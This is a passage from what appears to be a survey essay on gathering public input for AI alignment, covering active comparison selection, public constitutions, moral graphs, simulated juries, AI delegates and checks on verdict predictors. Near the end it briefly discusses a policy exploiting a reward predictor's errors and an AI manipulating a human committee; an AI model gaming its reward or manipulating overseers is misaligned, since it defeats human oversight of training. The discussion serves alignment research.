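Some comparisons teach a reward model more than others. The most efficient method that Asghari and colleagues tested looks for the informative ones in three steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts how likely each answer is to beat each of the others.
3. The algorithm requests a choice between the two answers on which the networks' predictions vary most.

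Suppose half of the networks give answer A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The variance is 0.16, and a verdict would help to show which half is right. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero, and another verdict would add little because the reward model already predicts an even split. The method can thus distinguish a question whose verdict the reward model can't yet predict from one that people are known to disagree about. In one example, the method selected a comparison between "positive" and "neutral" as descriptions of a comment's tone, and ranked "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" as the least useful comparison.

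With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. Asghari and colleagues also expect one million choices to match a billion, a 1,000-fold reduction, but they project this from a curve fitted to results that stop at 200,000 choices. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, supplied all the choices for training a smaller Gemma model. It used the same Bradley-Terry formula that the smaller model's reward model assumed, and real groups would choose less regularly.

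If the measured saving applied to group verdicts, 20,000 discussions could replace 200,000, reducing the time needed from 250,000 person-hours to 25,000. The same algorithm would also reduce the number of comparisons needed from separate raters, so discussion would still take 75 times as many person-hours per comparison. The algorithm uses each batch of 64 verdicts to choose the next batch of comparisons, so collecting 20,000 verdicts would take 313 rounds. Holding all 64 discussions in a round at the same time would require 320 people.

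The method selects discussions in which the winning side is uncertain, so it would select few on a contested question where the same minority always loses. Developers who want to know how strongly that minority objects, or why, would have to reserve some discussions for such questions.

### Rules that the public writes

If a group settles a rule and an AI judge applies it to every answer, the number of people needed doesn't grow with the length of the training run. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) took this approach from public input to a trained model in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

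The participants were 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, except that people with no familiarity with generative AI were screened out. They used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

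Polis sorts voters into groups that tend to vote alike, in this case two. Huang and colleagues scored each statement s by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The cut-off for group-aware consensus (GAC) was 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. Suppose group A contains two thirds of the voters and group B the rest. A statement with 90% support in group A and 85% in group B scores 0.77 and passes, while one with 99% and 65% scores 0.64 and fails, although both have about 88% support overall.

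*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this, because a large group can't outvote a small one that Polis has identified. But the score doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group oppose a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement still passes with a score of 0.81.

The researchers reworded the statements as instructions to an AI judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the models differed by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to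 one winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant. It appears to favour Anthropic's constitution, but the paper labels these scores inconsistently.

On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. It also answered some questions that the other model refused. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real. This is consistent with the public constitution's greater emphasis on objectivity. But nobody measured how well either model followed particular principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. Huang and colleagues compared two constitutions, so their results don't show whether public rules work better than separate ratings.

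Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, criticise such principles as too vague to guide a model. One of the public principles, for example, asks for the response with the most good qualities. Their alternative, the moral graph, records which values people consider wiser in a particular situation:

1. A participant chooses a contentious prompt, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion.
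2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what a good reply should pay attention to, and writes the answer up as a "values card".
3. The participant reads short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and says whether that person became wiser.
4. If a majority says yes, the system adds a link from the first value to the second.
5. PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, finds the values that the links lead to, counting indirect links as well.

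For the city charge, people might agree that someone who moves from "give a clear recommendation" to "show who bears the cost" has become wiser. If others see "help people weigh those costs themselves" as wiser still, the earlier votes also count towards this third value.

A trial with 500 Americans and three prompts produced 85 values and 100 links. The median participant took 15 minutes, which suggests roughly 125 person-hours in total. Afterwards, 89% said the graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked highest. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like progress, which may have encouraged people to agree. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. Participants saw other people's values but never talked to those people.

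The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* explains how a moral graph could supply a reward. For each prompt, the system would find the most similar part of the graph and select the wisest values there. A reward model would then estimate how well an answer applies those values. Designers would have to decide how far to follow indirect links, since few people may have voted directly for the values at the end of a long chain.

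The 2024 paper leaves training to future work. A Manifund funding page listed a fine-tuned model and an academic paper among a project's planned results. The Meaning Alignment Institute has released a fine-tuned model, *WiseLLama-8B*, but according to its model card, it was trained on synthetic conversations and has no accompanying paper, so its release doesn't show whether a graph made by the public improves a model.

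*STELA* is the closest of these projects to a deliberating jury. It recruited separate groups of women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Participants rated chatbot exchanges alone, discussed them with a moderator, and rated them again in private. In one exchange, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years of work experience ruled out a scholarship. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't decide this and referred the user to someone who could.

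Two researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules reflected what participants had said. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the content of these rules, but none of the content of the published rules for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. The difference shows what developers may overlook, but the discussions focused on speech that could offend these communities, so the rules don't cover everything a chatbot does. Participants didn't vote on the final rules, and Bergman and colleagues don't report training a model.

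In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI used individual rankings to revise the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices in writing. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

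Researchers and an automated system used these disagreements to propose changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review. The company did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It acknowledges that people judged each case in isolation and that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, so the changes may have reached later models, but the study didn't measure their effect on training.

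None of the four projects combined live discussion with model training:

| Project | Did participants exchange reasons? | Result | Did it train a model on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | No, they wrote statements and voted on them | A constitution | Yes, with AI feedback |
| Moral graph | No, a chatbot interviewed them and they voted on stories | 85 linked values | No |
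| STELA | Yes, in moderated groups | 38 rules | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | No, they ranked answers alone and wrote reasons | Changes to the Model Spec | No |

An experiment that does combine them would take fairly little of participants' time. The discussions in *STELA* took 88 person-hours, about a twentieth of what 100,000 separate ratings would need. Researchers could train one model on rules from discussion groups and another on rules from people who vote alone, using the same controlled comparison as Huang and colleagues. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public could also help decide what data developers collect and what objective they train for, decisions that each affect the whole run.

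### Simulated participants

A model could simulate the jurors. RLCF relies on predictions of raters' judgments, and other proposals use simulated elections. A simulated jury could judge millions of answers, but the model would have to predict what particular people think and how discussion would change their minds.

Predictions of individual views look good by some measures. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises experiments in which a model predicted a particular person's survey answers. One experiment divided the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the model matches 66%, the normalised accuracy is 0.83. Models given an interview with the person scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for models given only the person's demographics. On economic games, normalised accuracy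 was 0.66.

Other results are weaker. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports that a small recent model predicted a person's exact answers about 57% of the time when given their full survey history. A summary of the most relevant evidence raised this to about 62%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that models of particular people were only modestly more accurate than a generic model, and that their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real person's.

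A model's predictions can be accurate yet correlate weakly with people's actual answers. If 90% of people support a policy, a model that predicts everyone will support it is right 90% of the time but wrong about every opponent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in personality questionnaires. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average, so their average error was low even though they revealed little about individuals. This is a serious weakness for a simulated jury, whose main purpose may be to represent people with unusual views.

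Simulated discussion raises further doubts. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes discussions of public issues among agents based on six language models. The agents often changed their positions, but they did so about as much when they couldn't see one another's arguments, and much less when their starting positions were restated. The changes therefore didn't show that the agents had persuaded one another.

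The same researchers built agents from the profiles of participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on building nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed between surveys. The researchers suggest using such simulations to find arguments and perspectives. That would still be useful, because a simulated discussion might produce the objection about the hospital cleaners, and a real jury could then decide how much it matters.

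Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of the Wason card puzzle with language-model agents. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. The simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points, and their consensus did not indicate accuracy. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap remained when Shao compared groups with matched participation.

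The choice of model also affects how easily simulated people change their minds. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), Llama agents usually accepted an opponent's opinion. Mistral agents accepted an opinion more readily the more it favoured the statement under discussion, and were reluctant to accept opinions against it, whatever their own position. Populations of agents tended to end up agreeing with the statement.

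A simulated jury that exaggerates consensus would distort the reward. Suppose the reward for each answer is its share of the votes, and a real jury of ten prefers answer B to answer A by 6 votes to 4. B gets a reward 0.2 higher than A's. If the simulated jury splits 9 to 1, the gap is 0.8, and a policy trained with a KL penalty would move much further towards B than the real verdict justifies.

### Delegates that people can correct

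*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for AI delegates, which are simulated participants that their users can inspect and correct. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for the user and rank candidate statements, some of which the delegates write themselves. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine.

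The platform had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents when Low and colleagues analysed it. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, but it suggests that agents express the model's own view when they don't know what their user thinks.

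Users could correct this, but only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform revised one. A correction changes the agent's later contributions but not those it has already made to other deliberations on similar subjects.

Low and colleagues also found a trade-off between broad acceptance and usefulness when they had two AI models judge ten ways of writing a group statement. The platform's own voting method produced the most representative statements, but a single model instructed to be specific wrote the most practical ones. The two judges rated that model's statements 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5 for practicality, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for the voting method's. The human users did not judge the statements, so it is unclear whether they would have felt represented.

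Nobody has used Habermolt's results to train a model. If developers tried, the interviews would be the main burden, since delegates need one on each topic to express varied opinions. Using delegates would also lose some of what people gain from discussion. Residents learn something when a commuter explains the early shift to them, but they may never hear the explanation if their delegates hold the conversation. Low and colleagues leave open whether deliberation by delegates can change the views of the people they represent.

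### Can an accurate prediction replace the committee?

Suppose these weaknesses disappear and a model can predict a group's verdict almost perfectly. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Bridgers, Jain and colleagues' *Human-AI complementarity*, argued that real meetings would then be unnecessary. A committee is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict what the committee would say about a proposal and use the prediction as feedback. Steiner added that relying on a physical committee gives an AI more opportunity for manipulation.

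Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and keep checking because values change and systems drift. They accepted that less human input might be enough once a model had passed such checks.

The reply is convincing for training, which pushes the policy toward answers that the predictor scores too highly. A predictor that was accurate last month may be wrong about the answers the policy writes today. Steiner is right that nobody can bribe or flatter a predicted committee, but the policy can exploit the predictor's errors in much the same way.

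Whether prediction is enough also depends on what the verdict is for. If developers want an accurate judgment about traffic, an equally accurate prediction works just as well. But if they want people to accept the rules that govern a chatbot, a prediction is a poor substitute, just as a perfect election forecast wouldn't give the winner a mandate.

Real groups should check the model on new answers from the current policy, including those with the highest predicted rewards, where errors are most likely to matter. Some answers should go to two separate groups to measure how often groups agree. If they reach the same verdict only 80% of the time, a model that matches 76% of verdicts is almost as good a guide as another group.

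Overall accuracy can hide failures on minority views. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population, a model that correctly predicts 95% of the majority's votes but only 40% of the minority's is still right 89.5% of the time. The checks should therefore report results for minorities separately. They should also record each person's vote before and after discussion, because a model could predict final votes fairly well just by assuming nobody changes their mind.

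Developers also need to detect a decline in the model's accuracy early enough to act on it. They would need about 290 discussions per check to have an 80% chance of noticing that the model's agreement with real verdicts had fallen from 80% to 70% since the previous check. Each check would take roughly 370 person-hours, so ten checks would take about 3% of the time needed to discuss all 100,000 comparisons. If predicted approval kept rising while real approval stayed flat, developers would have to pause training and refit the model to the new verdicts.
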